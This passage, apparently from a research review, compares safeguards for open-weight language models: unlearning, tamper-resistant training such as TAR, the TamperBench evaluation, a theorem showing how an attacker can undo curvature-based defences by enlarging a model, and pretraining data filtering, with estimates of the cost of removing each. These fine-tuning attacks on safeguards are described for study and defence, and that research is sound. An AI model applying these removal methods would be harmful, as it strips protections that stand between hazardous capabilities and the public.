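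| with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

MCU hardly helps on its own. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and adding MCU takes off another three to nine points. Because CIR also steers changes away from the dominant components, its success supports the general account more than MCU in particular. The combined method left the model's biology accuracy close to chance after relearning and lowered its MMLU score by only 0.6 points, a large improvement on the methods Deeb and Roger tested.

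Xiao and colleagues prefer to report the gap between the scores before and after relearning, which makes MCU look a little better. On the hacking questions, MCU shrank the gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of that reduction came from a higher score before relearning. The result can also depend on how many components the developer subtracts. With two components, the biology score after relearning was 36.7, which was worse than with CIR alone. With four, it was 24.3.

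In a better test of the theory, they subtracted the same number of components but varied which ones. Subtracting the strongest components gave a score of 31.6 on the hacking questions after relearning, compared with 36.9 for components from the middle of the ranking and 37.6 for random directions. The strongest components therefore seem to matter, though the difference is five or six points.

### The claim of almost irreversible forgetting

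Singh and colleagues make the boldest claim. The subtitle of their paper promises "almost irreversible forgetting", and their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea" while keeping its other answers as they were. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities P and Q are apart by comparing each with their average M:

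JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this one is bounded. It also starts gently. If the original model gives the first token of "No idea" a probability of 0.001, the ordinary divergence pushes on the model's raw scores with a strength of about 2, and the Jensen–Shannon version with about 0.007. Singh and colleagues argue that the violent start is what damages a model's other abilities.

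Their test for forgetting is stricter than most. They put each question in up to 16 wordings, with and without other solved questions in front, and counted a fact as remembered if the model got it right even once. An AI grader judged the answers, and people who checked its verdicts almost always agreed. For the hardest version of their main relearning test, they trained each unlearned model for 600 steps on facts about related events, such as other space missions for the Challenger disaster:

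| Method | Forget questions answered after unlearning | After relearning | After relearning, with unlearning twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 2% | 53% | 53% |
| RMU | 12% | 24% | 23% |
| JensUn | 0% | 23% | 3% |

The original model answered 76 per cent of the questions. At the standard length of 200 steps, JensUn matched RMU after relearning, although it had damaged the model's general abilities less. The 3 per cent result needed 400 steps.

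Singh and colleagues then ran a test closer to Deeb and Roger's. They retrained a JensUn model on the unlearned facts about two of the five events and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of the 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model could answer about 76 per cent of these questions, or 46, retraining recovered roughly a fifth of those 46 answers. In a smaller test on the Salem witch trials, retraining on half of the 20 facts recovered one of the other ten.

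A fifth is far below the 88 per cent that Deeb and Roger found for older methods, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Singh and colleagues asked open questions. A model may pick the right date from four choices without being able to produce it unaided. The sample is also small, and 9 correct answers out of 60 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8 to 26 per cent.

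In this one kind of attempt, 1,000 steps of training, at least two and a half times as many as the unlearning itself took, did not fully reverse it. Both processes need very little compute, however, and a JensUn run took only about 15 minutes on two chips. Singh and colleagues also ran all these tests on their own method, and designers of such safeguards often report more resistance than outside testers can confirm. The evidence supports calling the unlearning "hard to reverse with 1,000 steps of this kind of training", which is a much weaker claim than "almost irreversible".

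### From a hundred facts to a field of knowledge

Most of this evidence comes from small sets of separate facts. Deeb and Roger needed facts that couldn't be inferred from one another, because otherwise training on T would have taught V. They point out that the method therefore can't test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, where training on one part improves the rest. For similar reasons, they dropped the skill-based questions from their set on hazardous knowledge. Singh and colleagues chose obscure events, which have fewer links to the model's other knowledge.

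The facts in a field like virology, by contrast, support one another and rest on general biology that a developer wants to keep. Someone who restores part of the field can work out some of the rest, and the model can infer more from what the developer left in. The developer would also have trouble listing everything the model should forget.

Some evidence suggests that unlearning gets harder as the amount of information to remove grows, even with simple facts. Singh and colleagues used JensUn to remove facts about ten famous people from a model, then repeated the test with twenty people and the same settings. The share of direct questions the model could still answer rose from 6.1 to 16.9 per cent, and the share of fill-in-the-blank questions from 16.3 to 20.4 per cent. Better settings might have narrowed the gap.

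Small sets are therefore more useful for exposing weak methods than for certifying strong ones. Separate facts should be easier to erase than a whole science, so a method that only hides them is unlikely to erase a science. But success on separate facts doesn't show that a method can erase a science, and 9 answers out of 60 on three historical events would be a poor basis for estimating how hard it is to restore a model's knowledge of virology.

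### Distilling the model into a fresh network

Two costlier approaches have at least been tested on broader targets, including a whole language and all of biology. One builds on distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

Lee and colleagues first tested the best that unlearning can achieve. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to the English-only model's, even on Korean text, so that it behaved as if it had never learned Korean. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same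 outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

The two models produced the same outputs from very different weights. Fine-tuning changed how the bilingual model used its Korean but left much of the Korean in place, whereas the fresh network never learned any. This suggested unlearning first and then distilling the result into a fresh network. Lee and colleagues tested this with three unlearning methods on Korean and on arithmetic, where they removed multiplication and division from a model with 300 million weights but kept addition and subtraction. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the models they were distilled from, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never been trained on the subject. The relearning runs for Korean used about 8 million tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the pretraining text.

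How well the student resisted relearning depended on its teacher. In arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with RMU still got 6.8 per cent of the forbidden problems right, and only 62 per cent of the permitted ones. Its student resisted relearning less well than the student of a teacher that got 1.3 per cent of the forbidden problems and 80 per cent of the permitted ones right.

The price of all this is close to that of training the model again. In the Korean experiment, the student had to read the same 2 billion tokens as the original. To bring the cost down, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing, and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

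θ = (1 − α) θᵤ + αβN,

where θᵤ are the unlearned weights, N is random noise and β scales the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 only noise remains. More damage takes longer to repair but leaves less of the hidden knowledge. For Korean, the gain in resistance was roughly proportional to the computing time. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing cost. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, where filtering requires a decision about every document.

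A test on a more realistic model was less convincing. Lee and colleagues applied a mild form of UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B to remove hazardous biology and hacking knowledge. This slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score fell by about 4.9 per cent on average, and some less compute-intensive methods achieved a similar trade-off between forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame insufficient repair, since they could distil on only 0.015 per cent as much text as Google had used for pretraining. They may be right, but the strong results are still limited to models with 300 million weights or fewer.

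### Gathering a subject into weights that the developer can delete

The other approach begins at the start of training. In 2024 Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which directs the updates from training text on a chosen subject into a reserved part of the network. After training, the developer deletes that part, which ideally removes the model's knowledge of the subject.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, in work from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The developer reserves a small share of every layer for the unwanted subject and sorts the training text into three groups:

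- Text that is clearly on the subject may change only the reserved weights. The training program calculates the full update and then sets the part for all other weights to zero.
- For text that is clearly on other subjects, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Text that the classifier is unsure about trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

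At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. In one experiment, these weights made up 1 of the 32 attention heads (the units that relate words to one another) and 64 of the 2,048 other processing units in each layer.

Gradient masking differs from simply leaving documents out in how it treats the uncertain group. When a filter misses a document on biology, the model learns from it like any other. Under gradient masking, the reserved weights already handle biology by then, so they absorb most of what the missed document teaches. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. As they hid more of the Spanish labels, the masked model's Spanish improved more slowly than the filtered model's. Less Spanish also leaked into the general weights as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.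 However, the masked model was somewhat worse at English than the filtered one.

The main test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Masking made training on everything else 6 per cent slower. Shilov and colleagues then trained the finished model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did, and compared it with three alternatives:

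| Safeguard | Biology tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment as well | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking was seven times as hard to undo as RMU and as hard to undo as the strictest filter. It also kept more of the knowledge of neighbouring subjects that the strict filter removed. But the developer still has the full model from just before the deletion, so undoing the deletion is hard only for people outside the company who haven't stolen the earlier weights.

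### What the extra spending buys

Safeguards that take more training to install seem to be harder to remove, but not proportionately so. This is a rough estimate from published settings, since no study compares all the methods on one model. When Lee and colleagues removed Korean with RMU, they used 500 updates on batches of four passages, or about 4 million tokens of Korean and probably as much English again. They then used 2 billion tokens for distillation, at least 240 times as much text. The distilled models relearned, at best, about as slowly as models that had never seen the subject. In the biology test by Shilov and colleagues, such models took around seven times as many tokens to learn the subject as RMU models took to relearn it. Using 240 times as much text to install the safeguard therefore means that removing it takes something like seven times as much.

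The gain from gradient masking is closer to proportional to the number of tokens it takes. Six per cent of a 2-billion-token training run is 120 million tokens, about 15 to 30 times as many as in the RMU run, for the same sevenfold gain.

Larger models make the comparison worse for the defender, because masking adds 6 per cent to the cost of the whole training run. On a $100 million run, that is $6 million. The attacker's cost can be estimated from the removal test in *Deep Ignorance*, which cost an estimated $200 for 305 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion weights. At that rate, 13 million tokens would cost about $9 and 92 million about $60. Shilov and colleagues measured those token counts on a model a twenty-seventh of that size, and a larger one may need more or fewer. But even the $60 figure would have to be about 100,000 times higher to match the defender's $6 million.

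This is because even a perfectly unlearned model lacks only the deleted subject and still has everything else it learned, including how to read and reason. Teaching it one field takes a small fraction of the effort that went into the rest, and no method of deletion can make unlearning harder to reverse than that. Developers can, however, reach this limit more cheaply. If a company already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one for sale, as many do, the only extra expense is the short unlearning run beforehand.

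## Training meant to resist tampering

Refusal training and most unlearning methods prepare a model for users' requests, but not for someone who trains it further. In tamper-resistant training, a developer repeatedly attacks its own model with further training before release and adjusts the weights until those attacks stop working. The developer hopes that real attacks will then fail too.

Henderson and colleagues tried this in 2023 on a small text model. In 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues developed the best-known version for chatbots, tampering attack resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume the attacker has the weights but won't spend a large share of what pretraining cost.

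### How TAR simulates an attacker

TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to be robust. In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct first unlearned a hazardous subject through a method similar to RMU. TAR then trains the model in two nested loops.

The inner loop simulates an attack by copying the current weights θ and fine-tuning the copy for 64 steps on text about the hazardous subject, using data drawn from a prepared set of attacks. The outer loop measures how much hazardous ability the copy has regained and changes the original weights so that the same attack would have restored less of it. The program then discards the copy and starts again, for 750 rounds in all.

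The defender looks for the weights that minimise

λ₁ × E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ).

In this formula, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks in the set. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is high when an attack has succeeded. L_retain preserves useful ability. It combines the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty for changes in the model's internal activity. For biology, λ₁ was 4 and λ₂ was 1.

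To improve θ, the outer loop needs an estimate of how a small change in the starting weights would alter the result 64 steps later. Tracing that effect through every step would take a lot of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift, attack(θ) = θ + Δ, and applies the correction calculated at θ + Δ directly to θ. This shortcut ignores how Δ would change with the starting weights.

Much depends on the choice of L_TR. Earlier work simply maximised the attacker's prediction loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss shot up during the first few steps of an attack and then fell back, so a slightly more patient attacker would have got through. They had more success by rewarding entropy,

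H = −Σ p log p,

which is highest when the model spreads its guesses evenly over all possible next tokens. With this loss, the protection eventually covered all 64 steps.

### What TAR achieved in its developers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished models in 26 ways for biology and 24 for chemistry and hacking, usually for 500 steps. The table gives average accuracy on proxy questions, where guessing would score 25. The last column covers MMLU subjects the model was not supposed to forget.

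| Subject | No safeguard | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Other subjects, before and after TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

The attacks recovered most of what RMU had hidden but little of what TAR had. However, TAR lowered the model's scores on everything else by an average of 10.6 points. TAR was also less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, the TAR model answered 63.9 per cent of harmful test prompts, compared with 72.5 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training, and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

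Training a model with TAR also takes far more computation than ordinary unlearning. Running one full simulated attack in each of the 750 rounds would take 48,000 fine-tuning steps, although the team used another shortcut to sample attacks more efficiently.

An average over 26 attacks can also hide the few that work. TAR was less resistant to some LoRA-style fine-tuning and to learning rates (which control the size of each update) outside the range used in its training. Tamirisa and colleagues showed that training against particular weaknesses could fix them, and expected later work to fix the rest.

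### Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training

Other defences change a model's internal activity without simulating a whole attack. Circuit breaking, or representation rerouting, records the model's original activity h₀ on harmful text and trains the model until its new activity h is at right angles to it:

(h · h₀) / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖) = 0.

The pattern that normally leads to a harmful answer then no longer forms. This works well against clever prompts, and Casper and colleagues note that it can also stop a model trained on filtered data from using dangerous text that a user supplies. Circuit breaking does little against further training. In the refusal tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, the circuit-broken model answered 84.8 per cent of harmful prompts after tampering, a worse result than that of the model with ordinary refusal training.

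Latent adversarial training looks for the small disturbance δ to the model's internal activity that does most to bring out harmful behaviour, and trains the model to behave safely in spite of it:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(h + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε keeps the disturbance small. Changing the weights also disturbs the activity, so a model that tolerates these small disturbances might also tolerate changes to its weights.

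Dahlgren and Muhamed compared the three defences on Llama 3 8B. They ran four attacks of 500 steps and scored the results with their integral of safety times ability. Latent adversarial training scored 0.321, circuit breaking 0.297 and TAR 0.145. The undefended model, the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, the gap between latent adversarial training and no defence is too small to show a real advantage. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, which had no special defence, scored highest at 0.358.

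TAR came last because of its ability score. Its safety averaged 0.917 over the attacks, but its ability averaged 0.144, which is lower than guessing would score on most of these questions. The model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

### Models built to break when someone retrains them

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and competent, so a defender can also try to make the two incompatible. In a "self-destructing" model, harmful fine-tuning is supposed to wreck the model's general ability. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe three recent designs:

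- CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error word.
- SEAM sets the gradients for harmful and useful behaviour against each other. A training step of size η that reduces the harmful loss changes the loss on useful tasks by about −η(g_c · g_h), where g_c and g_h are the gradients of the useful and harmful losses. If these point in opposite directions, their product is negative and the useful loss rises.
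- SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else, so that anyone who trains this habit away also damages its ability to follow instructions.

In the tests by Zloczower and colleagues, the trap often did too little damage. After long training on harmful examples, a CTRAP version of the Zephyr model rose from 0.028 to 0.521 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while its general ability fell by 13 per cent, from 0.574 to 0.501. That loss would inconvenience an attacker but is well short of a collapse.

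The trap also works only if the attacker trains the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three models without any training, including a self-destructing Llama.

### TamperBench

Each of these defences came with its own tests, which makes them hard to compare. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended. Two of these used circuit breaking or a later variant of it, one used TAR, and one used latent adversarial training. The fifth used ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse while its internal signal for refusal is disabled.

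The researchers tampered with every model in nine ways. Two methods fine-tuned the model on harmless data to simulate accidental damage, six used harmful data, and one disturbed the model's internal activity while it ran. For each pairing of model and method, an automated search ran 40 trials with different settings, making 7,560 trials in total. An AI grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The search kept the most harmful result that stayed within the 10 per cent limit on lost ability, measured on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

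The worst-case result was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Greater size didn't seem to help either. In a smaller trial with a single kind of harmful fine-tuning, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

Ordinary post-training had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their pretrained-only counterparts (an average harmfulness of 0.76 against 0.84 at 4 billion weights). Post-trained Llama models were generally more harmful than their counterparts, apparently because they gave better answers once they stopped refusing.

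The TAR model did best of the defended models, lowering the worst case from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any tampering, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 0.08 of this 0.27 gap to wrongly formatted answers and the rest to incorrect ones. Guessing would score about 0.10, since most questions have ten options. A developer who releases only the TAR version therefore withholds a capable model from all users, including attackers.

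The 10 per cent limit applies to each model's own starting score, so this damage doesn't count against the attacker. Someone who removes the TAR model's safeguards gets a harmful model with very little knowledge, and would do better to start from the undefended Llama, which is just as easy to download.

The team also installed seven defences themselves on three models. Four left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, but the tampered models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

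Several of the designers had assumed a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2 per cent of the data was harmful. They tuned two of the defences against it. Booster, which penalises the progress made by a simulated harmful step, reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also usually reduced the loss of general ability. But under the full-strength version of the attack, all of these models reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82.

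The benchmark covers safeguards that rely on refusal, so these results say little about models that lack the dangerous knowledge in the first place.

### Why developers and outside testers disagree

Casper and colleagues found a gap between designers' claims of resistance to tampering, which cited thousands of examples or more, and outside tests, which cited several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the different units, since ten thousand examples in batches of 32 make only 313 steps. The tests also differ.

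According to Qi and colleagues, an early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the current version claims resistance to hundreds. They also found that they could make TAR fail the paper's own 1,000-step tests just by reshuffling the training data.

RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal activity on harmful text into noise, had the same weakness. At two of the learning rates its designers tested, the worst of five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as one with no defence. A different version of the training software or a small change to the wording of the test questions could also overturn a result.

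RepNoise's designers knew that its success could depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and other chance choices. An appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that, under the same settings, the defence survived three passes through the harmful data with one seed but failed within one pass with another. The main results used a single seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) repeated an attack on RepNoise with three seeds and measured harmfulness, out of 100, at 16, 44 and 37. A newer defence called BECON scored 27, 25 and 25. A test using only the first seed would have ranked RepNoise ahead.

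A developer who runs an attack once learns whether it worked once, but an attacker can keep trying. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt breaks the defence, is 5 per cent. The defence will hold in a single test 95 per cent of the time, but an attacker who makes 40 independent attempts, as many as TamperBench's search, will succeed at least once 87 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a good search improves as it goes, which helps the attacker further.

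Attackers can also keep training a model for as long as they like. Zloczower and colleagues examined fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and found that each accounts for only some of what an attacker can do. Some protect the model against small shifts in its weights or activity, others scramble the harmful patterns present at release, and others, like TAR, train the model against a short simulated attack. Long enough training moves the model outside the range where the protection works.

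They tested six of the fifteen defences on four models by training the models on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than it began, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. One combination resisted the training: a defence called VAA kept Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model started with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Each run used a single seed, so a repeat could change how individual defences compare, but the models would probably still become more harmful.

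Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, give a more direct measure of how much training it takes to remove a safeguard. They counted the training steps that versions of Llama-3.1-8B needed to reach 60 per cent on hazardous-biology questions, at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, the TAR model had still not reached that score after about 500 steps. At the other four, it took between 66 and 126 steps, three to seven times as many as the ordinary model, which started from a higher score. The circuit-breaking model took between 23 and 33 steps at those four rates.

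*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* implies a cost of two cents a step, so the attacker's 126 steps cost about $2.50. Installing TAR involved up to 48,000 simulated steps. Even if the team's shortcut saved 90% of those, the defender's training was still about forty times as long as the attacker's.

### A limit on defences that slow training down

These are failures of particular defences, and a better defence might avoid them. In the same paper, Domenic Rosati, who had earlier led the work on RepNoise, and colleagues ask whether a whole class of defences can ever work.

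They describe tamper resistance as control over the convergence rate, meaning how quickly training reaches its goal. Training moves the weights downhill on a loss. How far each step can safely go depends on the curvature L, which is how sharply the slope can change. If a step is much longer than 1/L, it overshoots, so high curvature forces an attacker to take small steps. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, the best standard method is guaranteed to come within ε of the minimum after about

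k = √( 2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε ) − 1

steps, where θ₀ are the starting weights and θ* the weights at the minimum. Multiplying L by 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 100. A defender could in theory lengthen the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ instead, but a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks. Trapping the attacker in a poor local minimum is no easier, because such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find. That leaves curvature.

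The team built a defence called SpecDef to test this. It increases the largest singular values of some weight matrices, where a singular value measures how much a layer can stretch a signal. It then compensates elsewhere so that the model's answers stay practically the same. On a 20-billion-weight model, the calculation takes less than 15 seconds. At high enough settings, every ordinary attempt to retrain a Llama model that had undergone unlearning broke the model, while the defence changed the MMLU score by less than one point, which makes SpecDef an excellent safeguard by the measures used for TAR.

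The paper then proves that a knowledgeable attacker can undo it. The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't amplify signals too sharply, which is roughly true of standard designs. Under these conditions, a defender can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, so every defence of this type has to work through them. If M is the largest singular value in the defended model, an attacker can then reduce it to

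M^(1/k)

by making the model at most about k times as large. Training becomes fast again, at a cost that grows only in proportion to k.

A defender can't escape by choosing a bigger M. Suppose that ordinary training tolerates singular values up to some level m. The attacker needs M^(1/k) to be no greater than m, so

k = log M / log m.

With m at 100, a defence with M at a million requires k = 3, and one with M at a trillion requires k = 6, so squaring the strength of the defence only doubles what the attacker needs. In a test on a model with 360 million weights, the defence did somewhat better than this formula suggests. Making it a hundred times stronger raised the size the attacker needed from about 4 times to about 10 times that of the defended model. At the stronger setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which a good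 gaming computer can still handle.

The theorem covers defences that work by slowing training, so it doesn't show that tamper resistance is impossible. A self-destructing model may train quickly but lose its abilities in the process, and the proof doesn't clearly settle that case. Restoring the speed of training also doesn't give a model knowledge it never had. Rosati and colleagues recommend looking at secured hardware and encryption.

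### What friction is worth

Defenders of these methods can answer that a safeguard need not stop everyone to be useful. Qi and colleagues accept that the methods they broke may still make attacks harder in some cases. The attack in the theorem takes expertise, and Rosati and colleagues expect such barriers to deter people with little skill or money, but not a government building weapons. Tamirisa and colleagues also point out that American law expects developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and tamper resistance could become one of them.

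Better training might also make tampering harder. Casper and colleagues observe that TAR and similar methods train against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that training against more varied attacks might give protection that generalises. Running the defence for longer, or during pretraining, might also help. TamperBench offers a little support, since tuning improved some defences against weak attacks without further reducing the models' abilities. But the tuned defences still failed against full-strength attacks, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that there may be fundamental limits to what any training after pretraining can achieve.

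Cost is a weak barrier at present. If a larger model needed no more steps, the removal that cost $2.50 would cost about $370 on a model with a trillion weights, and only the first attacker would have to pay.

Training that only makes safeguards harder to remove is easier to justify as protection against accidental loss than against deliberate attack. In TamperBench, CRL, a method derived from circuit breaking, did not change average harmfulness after deliberate attacks, but after fine-tuning on harmless data it lowered the average from 0.35 to 0.26 without reducing the model's MMLU-Pro score. SpecDef would protect more completely against such accidents, but it currently blocks harmless training as well as harmful training, so a company could not adapt the model to its own work.

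## Filtering the training data

In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a chosen subject before training, so the model never learns from them. Refusal training, unlearning and tamper-resistant training all start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. To undo filtering, someone has to teach the model the missing material, which should take longer than recovering what a model has already learned.

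The fullest public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, and changed only the training text. They wanted to keep the models from learning biology relevant to weapons, and used WMDP-Bio to measure whether they had succeeded.

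### A keyword list and a classifier

Most documents in a web-scale collection have nothing to do with dangerous biology, so the team began with a check that takes little computing power. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B pick out technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats, then dropped terms that were also common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178. A program searched more than 400 million documents for these terms and flagged any document that contained two or more. The search needs no AI chips, and it cleared about nine documents in ten.

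On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but 56 per cent of everything it flagged was harmless. The team therefore trained a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, on about 198,000 labelled documents to check each flagged document and restore those it classifies as harmless.

The filter has two main versions. The strong filter uses the keyword list alone. It removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main training text and 9.36 per cent from a smaller, more scientific collection used at the end of training. The weak filter treats the main text in the same way but uses the classifier to review the smaller collection, which cut the share removed there to 4.96 per cent. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those given filtered data trained on some text twice.

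| Model | Biology questions, options shown | Biology questions, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25 per cent on the four-option biology questions. Filtering removed roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the prompt listed the options. It removed nearly all of that lead when the prompt left them out and the testers checked which answer each model gave the highest probability. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

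These figures exclude 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The team dropped them because always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B, a commercial model of similar size, scored 64.6 per cent on the remaining questions, so even the unfiltered model in this experiment had relatively little dangerous knowledge for a filter to prevent.

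### What the removal test cost

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the finished models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps, about 305 million tokens, on papers from the same field as the test questions. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered baseline. A model with circuit breaking (which disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers) returned to the baseline after a small part of this training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also removed that model's protection but had no effect on the filtered models. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own business is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

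A common rule of thumb gives the computation that a training run needs:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights. For the original training this comes to 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations. For the removal test it is 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The test thus used about 0.055 per cent as much computation as the training. The team's own figures for the filter can be set beside it:

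| Item | Share of training computation | Multiple of one removal test |
|---|---|---|
| One removal test | 0.055% | 1 |
| Running the classifier on all flagged text | 0.25% | 4 |
| Building and running the weak filter | 0.61% | 11 |
| Building the classifier and running it on all flagged text | 0.83% | 15 |

The most thorough version of the filter used about 15 times as much computation as the attack. Most of that went into building the classifier, mainly into using Llama models to label and rewrite its training examples. A developer can reuse the classifier for its next model.

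Because the attack did not fully restore the knowledge, it shows only that removing the filter takes at least 1/15 as much computation as installing it (R/I ≥ 1/15). The true ratio could be slightly or much higher, so this evidence does not show that removal takes less computation than installation.

The gap looks wider in chip time. The filtering run took 2,880 chip-hours, while the attacks took 34 (17 hours on two chips). Those 34 hours probably cover four separate attacks, since 0.055 per cent of the 15,632 chip-hours used to train one model is only about 9. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) also interpret the figure this way in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, and estimate that a single attack took about 10 chip-hours, or $50. That is a quarter of the $200 estimated in *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*.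 On this reading, the filter took nearly 300 times as much chip time as one attack. Much of this was inefficiency, because the chips did less than 5 per cent as many operations per second during filtering as during training. Better engineering could greatly reduce the filter's chip time.

Maiwald and colleagues also say that $50 is enough to reverse the safeguard, which goes further than the original results. The filtered models were still behind when the attack ended, so $50 is a lower limit on the cost of reversing the safeguard this way.

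The comparison should improve for the defender as models grow, because the compute needed for a filter depends on how much text the developer has to sort, whereas the compute needed for an attack depends on the size of the model. If the developer had trained a model a hundred times larger on the same text, the filter would have needed the same compute and the attack a hundred times as much, so R/I would have been at least about 7. Larger models usually get more text as well. If the larger model had been trained on twenty times as much text, the lower limit would be about 1, because running the classifier would take twenty times as much compute but building it would take no more. Both estimates assume that the larger model would also withstand an attack with 305 million tokens, which nobody has tested.

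### The price of the data

Someone trying to undo the filtering also needs training data. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues infer that collecting good material could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time, and they expect this to become the main obstacle. Computation is a smaller obstacle, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand at little extra cost.

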